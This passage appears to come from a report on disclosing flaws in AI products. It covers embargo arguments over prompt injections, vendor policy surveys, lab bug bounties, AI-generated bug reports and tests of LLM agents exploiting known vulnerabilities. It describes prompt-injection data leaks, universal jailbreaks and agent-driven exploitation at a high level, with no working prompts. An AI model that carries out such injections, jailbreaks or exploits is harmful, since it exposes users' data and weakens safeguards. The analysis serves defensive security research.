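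In his view, a successful prompt injection demonstrates a choice the vendor has made. An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it could do for its user, so a more capable agent is also more dangerous. Customers can't decide whether to accept that trade-off unless they see what can go wrong. He compares prompt injections to malware. Researchers who find a new malicious program share it with other defenders as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system.

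Bargury touches on a weakness in this comparison when he adds that what they share is really the program's hash, a short fingerprint that lets other people recognise a file but not recreate it. Criminals also usually have the malware already, whereas a researcher who publishes a new working prompt gives attackers the attack itself. Defenders get less from the prompt than from a hash, because a reworded prompt no longer matches. Bargury's analogy therefore implies that the finder should quickly publish what the attack can do but wait longer to publish its text. However, describing an attack as simple as Preamble's practically gives away the text.

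Bargury accepts that private disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw, and says that reports should concern an agent's architecture instead of a specific prompt. Several embargoes fall under this exception:

- OpenAI's second fix for the link prompt that Tenable reported changed how ChatGPT handled such links, so it didn't depend on recognising bad wording.
- The security company Aurascape reported a way to misuse ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. This comes from the finder's press release, and the flaw was minor, since it affected only temporary computers that each served a single user.
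- Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, reported that ChatGPT had leaked private data, including health information, from one user to another. OpenAI's page on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd lists the flaw as fixed, with a reward of $2,000 and the highest priority. The report had to be reopened before OpenAI accepted it. Uzonyi blames part of the trouble on the difficulty of telling leaked data from data that a model has made up.

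Google and OpenAI also made changes after the model-stealing report, although that attack didn't use prompt injection. In all these cases, the vendor could change something outside the model, such as how a link behaves or which options a customer can combine. The embargoed finding about ChatGPT's training data is closer to what Bargury describes, because OpenAI seems to have blocked one prompt while the memorized text remained in the model.

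His argument is therefore right about the wording of prompt injections but too broad for prompt injections in general. A vendor can often close the route by which injected instructions do harm, even if the model still obeys them. Attackers can use that route until the vendor closes it, so an embargo on that part of the report protects users.

The finder often can't tell at the start whether the vendor can close an attack route. In 2023, leaks through web addresses might have looked as permanent as prompt injection itself, yet OpenAI eventually found a broad rule against them. An initial private period gives the vendor time to say what it can change, and whether to stay silent longer depends on its answer. Publishing the details early could expose users if the vendor is rebuilding a feature, but if it only plans to block a phrase or add a warning to its documentation, it can do so within days,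 and users gain nothing from the rest of a 90-day embargo.

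## Surveys of AI vendors' disclosure policies

A finder can give a vendor a private period only if the vendor accepts reports and considers the flaw something it should fix. Piao and colleagues searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors on the vendors' websites, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They took the vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories ranging from model providers to coding assistants.

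The survey found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but paid nothing, and 8% gave little more than an email address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel, whereas 68% of data science and machine learning platforms had none.

The researchers divided what the 48 policies said about AI into 422 passages and coded each by topic. Two researchers independently coded a random 100 passages and agreed well, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One researcher coded the rest.

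### Which AI flaws vendors accept

The policies mentioned particular AI flaws as in or out of scope 140 times. The table gives the counts for six of these flaws. Model extraction means copying a model's inner workings by querying it, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
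| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The figures above come from the counts in the table in the paper. The paper's text instead gives 42% for harmful output and, in one place, 17% for hallucination.

These percentages are shares of mentions, not of vendors. The 71% for prompt injection means that at most ten of the 264 vendors explicitly accept reports of it.

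Vendors are most willing to accept a flaw when they define it by its effect. When they mentioned effects such as unauthorised access or damage to a system's integrity, they put them in scope 91% of the time. The same prompt injection could therefore be out of scope if reported as "prompt injection" but in scope if reported as a way to read another customer's files. This gives a finder good reason to demonstrate the effect before reporting, but doing so takes time, during which the finder is building a more dangerous version of the attack and the vendor doesn't know about the flaw.

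Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, five said the results couldn't be reproduced consistently, four thought the risk was low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. But a jailbreak confined to one session may still harm someone else, such as the target of a scam that the model helped to write.

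Only the inability to patch supports Bargury's case against embargoes. The objection about reproducibility is weaker, because an attack that works one time in ten is still useful to someone who can try it a hundred times. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's output include how often the bad output appears. A vendor could then assess an unreliable attack instead of rejecting it.

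### Three approaches, and what they leave out

Piao and colleagues classify 46 vendors (17%) as proactive. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports about AI and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate channel that pays no reward.

The 115 vendors (44%) classed as silent accept reports but don't mention AI flaws in their policies. Another 103 (39%) are classed as restrictive, although only seven of them refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel, and many of them may be young companies that haven't written a policy.

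Few vendors advertise a reward for AI flaws. The researchers found published rewards in 33 programmes, 20 of which used the same scale as for ordinary flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No programme paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

Only about 68 vendors, or a quarter of the sample, commit to a response time. These commitments appear in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of the other policies. Some vendors name a period, such as 90 days, while others promise only to reply as soon as possible. Guidelines on disclosure appear in 56% of the policies that mention AI and 50% of the rest, so a finder often can't tell from the policy when the vendor would accept publication.

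All these figures describe vendors' written rules, which can differ widely from how vendors treat the reports they receive. Cursor's policy doesn't mention AI flaws, yet Cursor has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak and several similar leaks, although the survey lists it among the vendors with only a side channel for reporting AI issues. Nobody checked whether the vendors that promise a reply within a set time keep that promise. The survey also doesn't cover the rules of ten private bounty programmes, because only invited researchers can see them.

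The written rules still influence timing because they are all that a stranger can consult before deciding whether to report.

### How far policies lag behind research and incidents

Piao and colleagues compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025. The first was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty.

Vendors' disclosure policies lagged most clearly on model extraction. Academics published the first extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The researchers found a much shorter lag for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which became widely known in late 2022 and 2023. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024.

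The paper dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection reports to 2020, giving March in one passage and June in another. Willison coined the term in September 2022, so Asana probably added it to its policy later. Without that example, vendors' rules on prompt injection came after the public discussion, probably by months rather than years.

The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and 260 papers from four security conferences. In the policies, 70% of AI mentions date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. Vendors seem to have rushed to write most of their rules after the problems were already familiar.

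Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation make up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Part of this mismatch may arise because the incident database relies heavily on press reports. Journalists can easily report on a chatbot's offensive answer, but they may not hear about a data leak if the vendor fixes it quietly or never notices it.

A vendor that was late to adopt a rule on AI flaws may still have accepted reports of them under its general terms or dealt with them internally. But until 2023, no vendor in the survey had explicitly said it would accept reports of ways to copy a model.

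### One flaw, many vendors

The finder's task gets harder when several products share a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Nine of the 12 systems offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations.

AI developers rarely pass reports on to competitors, so the finder must contact each company, work out whether the flaw is in scope and fill in a different form. Companies the finder has not yet contacted remain unaware of the flaw. Developers told researchers that they need to know the exact model version and whether the finder used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name, so the vendor may have to write back for these details before it can start work.

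Even an experienced coordinator can find it hard to start every vendor's clock on the same day. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) concerns two jailbreaks that worked on many popular chatbots with almost the same wording. It records these dates:

| Vendor | Notified | Notice before publication on 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days |
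| Meta | 18 March | 38 days |
| X | 8 April | 17 days |

The notice reports that various vendors changed their services, but only one of its seven entries includes a vendor statement. In it, DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. Outsiders cannot tell whether X needed more than 17 days or whether the other companies used any of their 50.

The researchers designed FLARE-AI to replace many reports with one. The finder answers a few questions that determine which parts of the form appear, and only six fields are required. The system then produces a machine-readable report, suggests which companies and coordinators it concerns, and sends it to those the finder selects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design.

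If every vendor receives the report on the same day, the finder can set one deadline for all of them, and no company learns of the flaw from a competitor's announcement. But every additional recipient could leak the report, and a vendor that fixes the flaw early may reveal it while others are still exposed. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping reports on its servers by default. The researchers haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to faster fixes.

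A shared form also leaves open how to respond when one vendor asks for more time. Longpre and Appel's 2025 proposal calls for a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to everyone affected, set the period before publication for sensitive flaws, and help handle requests for extensions. The center could weigh one company's request against the risk to all the other companies' users, which no single vendor has much reason to do.

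The center would also need better information about finders' plans to publish. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a finder has published or is about to, but among the 12 systems, only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms.

### Safe harbour since 2025

Testing whether a flaw affects eight products means accepting eight companies' terms of service. Cohen and Sherrets note in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that such terms often ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Their employer, HackerOne, runs bug bounties and would benefit from more testing, but Longpre and Appel share the concern. Longpre and Appel's proposal includes legal wording that developers could adopt.

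Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models comprehensively protected outside evaluators. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Overall, about a fifth of the vendors had such a clause. Both findings can be right, because a clause may protect people who look for ordinary security bugs but not those who test how a model behaves.

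US law leaves a similar gap. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Cohen's view that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. The Copyright Office also declined to create an exemption for AI research, partly because it thought the relevant copyright rule didn't apply (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*).

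In January 2026, HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies can adopt voluntarily. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action over that research. Johnson named no AI lab that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to his request for comment. The statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a flaw shared by several companies' systems is protected only against the companies that have adopted it.

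The major labs have made a firmer commitment in Europe. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign. The commitment protects evaluators whom a company has given access for monitoring serious risks, so it may not help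 a researcher who finds a leak without that access.

A vendor's disclosure terms can also prevent finders from coordinating with other vendors. Johnson quotes Anthropic's policy, which forbids finders to reveal even a flaw's existence to "a third party or to the public" without notice from the company. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate timing. Read literally, though, the rule prohibits both early notices like Project Zero's and warnings to other developers whose products have the same flaw.

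### When a finder has little reason to wait

A finder who keeps an embargo usually expects a fix, a reward or legal protection in return. A vendor that declares a flaw out of scope has normally offered none of these. If jailbreaks are out of scope, a finder who reports one has no agreed embargo to keep and loses no reward by publishing the same day, though the terms of service may still apply. Finders have nobody to agree an embargo with at the 96 vendors that have no reporting channel.

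Scope rules define what a vendor will handle or pay for, but an out-of-scope flaw can harm users as badly as any other. A vendor may also fix a flaw that its policy never mentions, as Cursor did. A short private notice is therefore worth trying even when a flaw is out of scope.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, bases private notice largely on whether the developer can fix the flaw. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and waits at most 60 days before publishing, unless both agree to wait longer. It counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible fix exists. For behavioural flaws, such as flattering or manipulating users, it decides case by case whether to give notice, considering whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether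 publication would help people choose a safer product.

Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer whose disclosure policy offers no safe harbour. Such a developer could have up to 60 fewer days to prepare a fix.

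## Bug bounty records at AI labs

A bug bounty pays people to report flaws and, usually, to keep them confidential. The vendor survey found published rewards for AI flaws in 33 programmes, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run some of the best known. These payments give finders a reason to tell the vendor first, but finders who want the money may have to give up setting a disclosure deadline, which is one of the few ways an outsider can hurry a vendor.

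### What the labs pay for

OpenAI launched its security bounty on Bugcrowd in April 2023. Rewards ran from $200 to $20,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and similar problems because it didn't consider them separate bugs it could fix directly. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced a new maximum of $100,000. In November 2026 the company increased its other rewards too. Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses.

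The vendor survey had listed OpenAI among the companies that directed reports of AI problems to a channel that offered no reward, but in March 2026 the company opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injections that make an AI agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope.

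OpenAI pays for only one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, and only when it comes from people OpenAI has selected. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that gets a model to answer a range of questions it should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got answers to five dangerous biology questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the reward.

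Anthropic tested unreleased safeguards in similar contests, with rewards of up to $15,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025. A jailbreak that works only against an unreleased safeguard exposes no users, so keeping it secret does the public little harm. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Anthropic's current maximum at $35,000. Anthropic's separate security bounty, public since May 2026, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code.

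Google moved its AI rewards into a separate programme in 2025. It pays most for attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. Another category covers attacks that manipulate another user's assistant, for example through a calendar invitation. Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* tells people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button rather than the rewards programme, because the button also records the context and the model version.

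Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer assistant. The business version, where Aim Labs found EchoLeak and Varonis found SearchLeak, had its own bounty for one month in early 2026. Only participants in a live hacking event could enter. Microsoft may still pay a standard award for a flaw outside a specific programme.

| Programme | Scope | Top reward | Publication and confidentiality |
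|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and other products | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Silence until OpenAI authorises publication (2023 rule) |
| OpenAI safety | Prompt injection, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks, by application | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
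| Anthropic security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | – | Silence until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks, by application or invitation | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI | Harmful actions, data leaks, model theft | $20,000 | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | Flaws in the consumer Copilot | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Silence until the fix, and attack details withheld for 30 more days |

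Maximum payouts differ widely for the kind of leak in the case histories. Microsoft pays up to $12,000 for a critical flaw that discloses information, and Google pays up to $20,000 for its most serious AI flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty could pay up to $7,500 for a prompt injection that empties someone's inbox, though staff may move the report to the security bounty if it fits there.

### What they have paid

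Bugcrowd displays a running total for OpenAI's security bounty. Four news reports recorded it: Fortune (2023) the day after the launch, Techopedia in about August 2024, eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* in March 2025, and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* in spring 2026.

| Date | Rewarded findings | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2023 | 14 | $1,287.50 |
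| About August 2024 | 112 | $503.76 |
| March 2025 | 209 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 417 | $590.95 over three months |

OpenAI rewarded about as many findings in the year after March 2025 as in the two years before. More people may have been looking, or OpenAI may have had more products to search.

Raising the maximum to $100,000 seems to have done little for the typical finder. OpenAI's rewards averaged $591 in those three months. At the past year's rate of about 17 rewards a month, that comes to roughly $30,000 in total, so nobody can have received the top reward. Even Uzonyi's report of leaked health information earned only $2,000. The November 2026 increases are more likely to change what finders receive, because they also apply to medium- and high-severity flaws.

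If $591 were the average for the whole life of the programme, OpenAI would have paid about $250,000 for all 417 findings. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports a larger total for a single invitation-only AI event in Tokyo, where participants filed over 70 reports and earned over $400,000. Google invited skilled people and gave them a few targets, so their findings were probably more serious. Google paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, but that total covers everything from Android to Chrome, so it is a poor guide to AI bounties.

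Microsoft's total is similarly broad. Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 each, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*.

These totals exclude rejected reports, so they don't show how hard it is to get paid. They also don't show how long the fixes took. The fix times in the case histories are public because Tenable, Radware and Varonis published them, and those firms may not be typical of the people who collect bounties.

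Nobody can count the findings that people never submit. A security firm can gain more from publicity about a ChatGPT leak than from a $600 payment, and a criminal may gain more by exploiting the leak. Low bounty payouts could therefore mean that a product has few flaws or that people who find flaws don't submit them.

### The dispute over the safety bounty

According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid for only six findings by June 2026, and rewards over the previous three months averaged $250, the program's minimum. Every reward in those three months must therefore have been $250. The first two rewards, which Quinn recorded within days of the launch, had averaged $500.

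*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* treats six rewards as very few because it dates the programme to July 2025. OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026, so unless there was an earlier private phase, the six rewards came in about three months. That is still a much slower rate than the security bounty's, which was about six rewards every 11 days.

According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Other possibilities are that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI defines a valid report narrowly to save money. The minimum payments are consistent with robust systems if the findings were minor, but they are also consistent with OpenAI trying to save money. OpenAI publishes no list of accepted and rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. It plans to list confirmed CVEs with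 links to its advisories, but a safety report that OpenAI doesn't consider a security vulnerability probably won't get a CVE.

The author also objects to the rule that an attack must work at least half the time, since an unreliable attack can still do substantial damage. The programme's detailed rules, unlike the announcement, allow less reliable attacks if the effect is serious, but the finder has to show that the result wasn't a fluke.

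Reliable attacks make it easier for vendors to check whether a fix has worked. If an attack succeeded half the time before a fix, and the fix did nothing, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. If the attack succeeded one time in ten, staff would need 33 failures in a row for the same confidence. Pogorelec reports OpenAI's related argument that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see when an attacker can exploit it. But a computer can easily run an attack 33 times, so the need to test fixes seems a better reason to pay less for unreliable attacks than to exclude them.

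The post also proposes that labs pay for any jailbreak that reveals dangerous information. OpenAI says it excludes disallowed content because the problem is complex and ordinary security fixes don't address it. This is true of most jailbreaks, but the biology bounties show that OpenAI will pay for some anyway when the possible harm is large enough.

### Payment for silence

According to Programmer DD's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, finders originally had to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it would typically do within 90 days. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, called this requirement "shortsighted" in a 2023 interview with Alexander Culafi of TechTarget. She said the best researchers refuse to sign such agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about problems OpenAI chooses not to fix.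 OpenAI's current disclosure page sets no deadline for a fix or for publication.

Anthropic's terms of 7 May 2026 forbid the finder of a flaw from revealing even that it exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that the finder may publish. This ban has no time limit, but when Anthropic finds a flaw in another vendor's product, it gives that vendor 30 or 45 days.

Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on 20 November 2026, a finder who sets a deadline for the fix at any point loses the bounty. Finders must stay silent while Microsoft works on a fix. They can then describe the flaw in general terms, but must withhold working attack code and other details useful to attackers for another 30 days. Microsoft can demand the bounty back from anyone who breaks these rules.

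In Arora and colleagues' model, vendors patch faster because they believe the finder will publish. Tenable's experience with the link prompt suggests that the threat of publication has some value. Under Microsoft's rule, a finder who sets a deadline for publishing gets no bounty. Security firms can probably afford that, but researchers who live on bounties may not be able to, so the rule mostly deters finders who need the money from putting pressure on Microsoft.

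The 30-day delay after a fix is easier to justify for software that users have to update, because it gives them time to install the fix. Users don't have to install a server-side fix, so the delay is useful mainly if somebody tests the fix during it. A 30-day rule would still have allowed Radware to publish its ShadowLeak email when it did.

The non-disclosure agreements for the biology bounties cover more than the attack. OpenAI's April programme applied its agreement to every prompt, answer, finding and communication. OpenAI has a strong reason to hide a prompt that unlocks advice on biological weapons, particularly if it can't block reworded versions. But an agreement this broad also stops participants from saying that the safeguards failed, so the public learns whether anyone succeeded only if OpenAI announces it.

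### Who gets paid for an extension

When two people report the same flaw, the first to report it is normally paid. Anthropic pays for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce. Microsoft pays for the first eligible report, though it may also pay for new information in a later one. These rules lead finders to report flaws sooner, but also discourage them from discussing a half-finished attack with colleagues who might report it first.

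But the pay scales also reward thoroughness. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays $12,000 for a complete report of a critical information leak and $1,200 for an incomplete one, so a finder may want to keep working before telling anyone. Microsoft reduces this temptation slightly by considering, but not promising, an extra payment if the finder supplies a working attack within 90 days.

The second person to report a flaw may have to stay silent without being paid. Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* apply its disclosure policies to every report made through the platform, including duplicates and reports that a vendor considers out of scope or invalid. OpenAI runs its bounties on Bugcrowd, so a finder who could have published a jailbreak immediately may lose that right by reporting it there, even though OpenAI has no plans to pay for the report or fix anything. Finders who want to keep the right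 to publish an out-of-scope flaw should report it to the company directly.

A duplicate report also shows that more than one person has found the flaw, which makes keeping it secret less useful. Bounty programmes for AI products presumably have records of duplicates like the ones Herr and colleagues used for Chrome and Android. Publishing the number of duplicates wouldn't reveal anything about a particular flaw, but it would help answer the question Rescorla and Ozment disagreed about.

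Whether a follow-up finding earns a new reward depends on how it extends the earlier one. Using an attack against another company's product can earn a new reward each time, as it did for Guan and colleagues. Anthropic paid them $100, the amount its terms now set for reports that lead only to a warning in its documentation.

Anthropic's terms also leave finders free to report similar flaws in other organisations' products, and commit Anthropic to never trying to restrict this. A finder can therefore tell a competitor that its assistant is vulnerable, but the confidentiality rule apparently prevents them from adding that Claude has the same problem.

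Bypassing a fix is a less certain way to earn a bounty. Microsoft requires that a flaw work on the latest, fully patched version of the product, and a successful bypass meets that condition. But Microsoft normally doesn't pay Copilot bounties for publicly known flaws, or for types of flaw it is already trying to stop with a broader measure. Anthropic pays a single bounty for all vulnerabilities that share an underlying cause. Neither company explicitly states in its terms whether a bypass of an earlier fix counts as new.

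Whether two prompt injections count as separate flaws depends on what the vendor calls the cause. If the cause is the web address that carries the data out, ZombieAgent and ShadowLeak could count as separate flaws. If it is the model's inability to separate instructions from data, nearly every prompt injection has the same cause, and only the first report would earn a bounty. A vendor probably wouldn't apply the rule so harshly, but a finder can't be sure before doing the work.

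Anthropic says it is rebuilding the step at which Claude Code, its coding agent, asks permission to run a command. It still welcomes reports of ways around that step, but says it will probably close them as duplicates if the new design will fix them. This is reasonable if the redesign arrives soon, since paying for 20 variations on a problem that staff are already fixing would achieve little. Until then, attackers may be able to use each unpaid variation against users, and the person who finds it has no financial reason to report it.

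Vendors could instead pay people specifically to attack a new fix. OpenAI already plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing newly launched features, and the same arrangement would suit a fix like the one for ShadowLeak.

Combining flaws is a third case. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes a link that only redirects visitors to another site, but accepts it if the finder combines it with another flaw to do more damage. SearchLeak and Tenable's url_safe bypass both depended on a trusted Microsoft site contacting or forwarding to another site. Someone who finds such a link first has a reason to withhold it until they find a second flaw, and Microsoft can't fix it in the meantime unless somebody else reports it.

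### Reports written by AI

Language models have made bug reports easy to write, and many describe flaws that don't exist. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026 and that most were false alarms or poor work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had suspended their bounty in January.

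False reports delay fixes for real flaws because staff have to read them first. Suppose staff can just keep up with incoming reports, and then four times as many arrive every day for three weeks. Each day adds three days of work to the backlog, which reaches 63 days by the end. A real report submitted then would wait through more than two-thirds of a 90-day embargo before anyone read it. Staff can reject obvious nonsense faster than this assumes, but eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* notes that the false reports often look polished.

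Companies first responded by asking for more proof. In March 2026 Google began requiring stronger evidence for some reports on its open-source software, such as a demonstration in a standard testing tool. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) called this a refusal of AI-generated reports, which goes further than Google's own wording. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. Microsoft can suspend people who send many reports that no human has checked.

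On 1 October, Google went beyond requiring stronger proof and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. The bounty had paid between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, adds that Google still accepts reports about the software's supply chain, and that flaws closely linked to its AI products belong to a different programme. Google promises an update in early 2027.

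Anyone can therefore still report a Gemini leak, but the pause affects people who find flaws in the open-source components that AI products share with other software. Google suggests that they try its other programmes or submit a security improvement for a reward. Those who do neither have lost one of the usual reasons to stay silent.

Other programmes have become more selective. In July GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple can freeze a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unchecked AI submissions, and can remove the researcher after more than two freezes. These rules favour people with a good record. An unknown researcher with a real flaw may have to wait longer or provide more proof, and Apple's limit on open reports has already affected the reporting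 of at least one valid Mac flaw.

Some of the extra reports describe real flaws, and these cause delays too. In April 2026, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in open-source software. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) attributes the pause to reports arriving faster than the recipients could assess them and fix the flaws. Microsoft's total for the year to June 2026 was a record, and AI-driven reports rose sharply in the second half of that period. Better filters would remove the false reports, but somebody would still have to fix the real flaws. OpenAI now uses its own models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, which could shorten the wait if the fixes work.

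## Experiments on what can be rebuilt from partial information

Withholding the details of an attack, as Microsoft's bounty rules require, protects users only if attackers can't easily work those details out. Researchers can test this with flaws that vendors have already fixed, by varying how much information an attacker gets about each flaw and counting the successes. In recent tests the attacker is an AI agent. Researchers can run the agent again with one clue removed and, unlike a person, it won't remember the answer.

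### From a patch or a description to an attack

*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) described software that compared a program before and after a patch and produced an input that triggered the flaw in the old version. It succeeded on all five Microsoft programs tested, usually within minutes. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of Windows computers to check for a new patch, so the team argued that whoever received a patch first could attack most of the others.

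The software handled only flaws that the vendor had fixed by adding a check on incoming data, since such a check shows which data the old version mishandled. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) also objected that "exploit" in the paper by Brumley and colleagues doesn't mean a working attack, and that the software automated just one of the many steps needed to build one. The objection is fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that made the program break a safety rule as an exploit, and some of those inputs might only crash it. Later tests also vary in whether they require a crash or a working attack, which is much harder to produce.

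Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested descriptions instead of patches. They had a GPT-4 agent attack 15 known flaws in open-source software. The agent exploited 13 (87%) in at least one of five tries when given the descriptions from the CVE entries, but only one (7%) without them. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

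The team concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Judging by their figures, the description seems to have helped with both. Without it, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one of those five.

The size of the gap is uncertain. With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for the higher figure and 0% to 32% for the lower one. The 87% counts a success if any of five tries worked, and single tries succeeded 40% of the time. The agent could search the web, so a description may have led it to someone else's write-up. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, point out that the researchers built the test set by hand and that people had to judge some of the results.

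The test also compares a full description with none. Vendors typically patch a flaw before its CVE description comes out, so the test mainly concerns users who haven't installed the patch. It doesn't show what an attacker could do with a vague notice during an embargo.

### How the gap has changed

Later tests used more flaws and found smaller gaps. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of 40 web application flaws without a description and up to 25% with one.

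*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. The task was only to produce an input that crashed the old version of a program and not the fixed one. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws with the source code alone, and on 9.4% when it also had a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Telling it where the program crashed, and then showing it the fix, raised the rate further.

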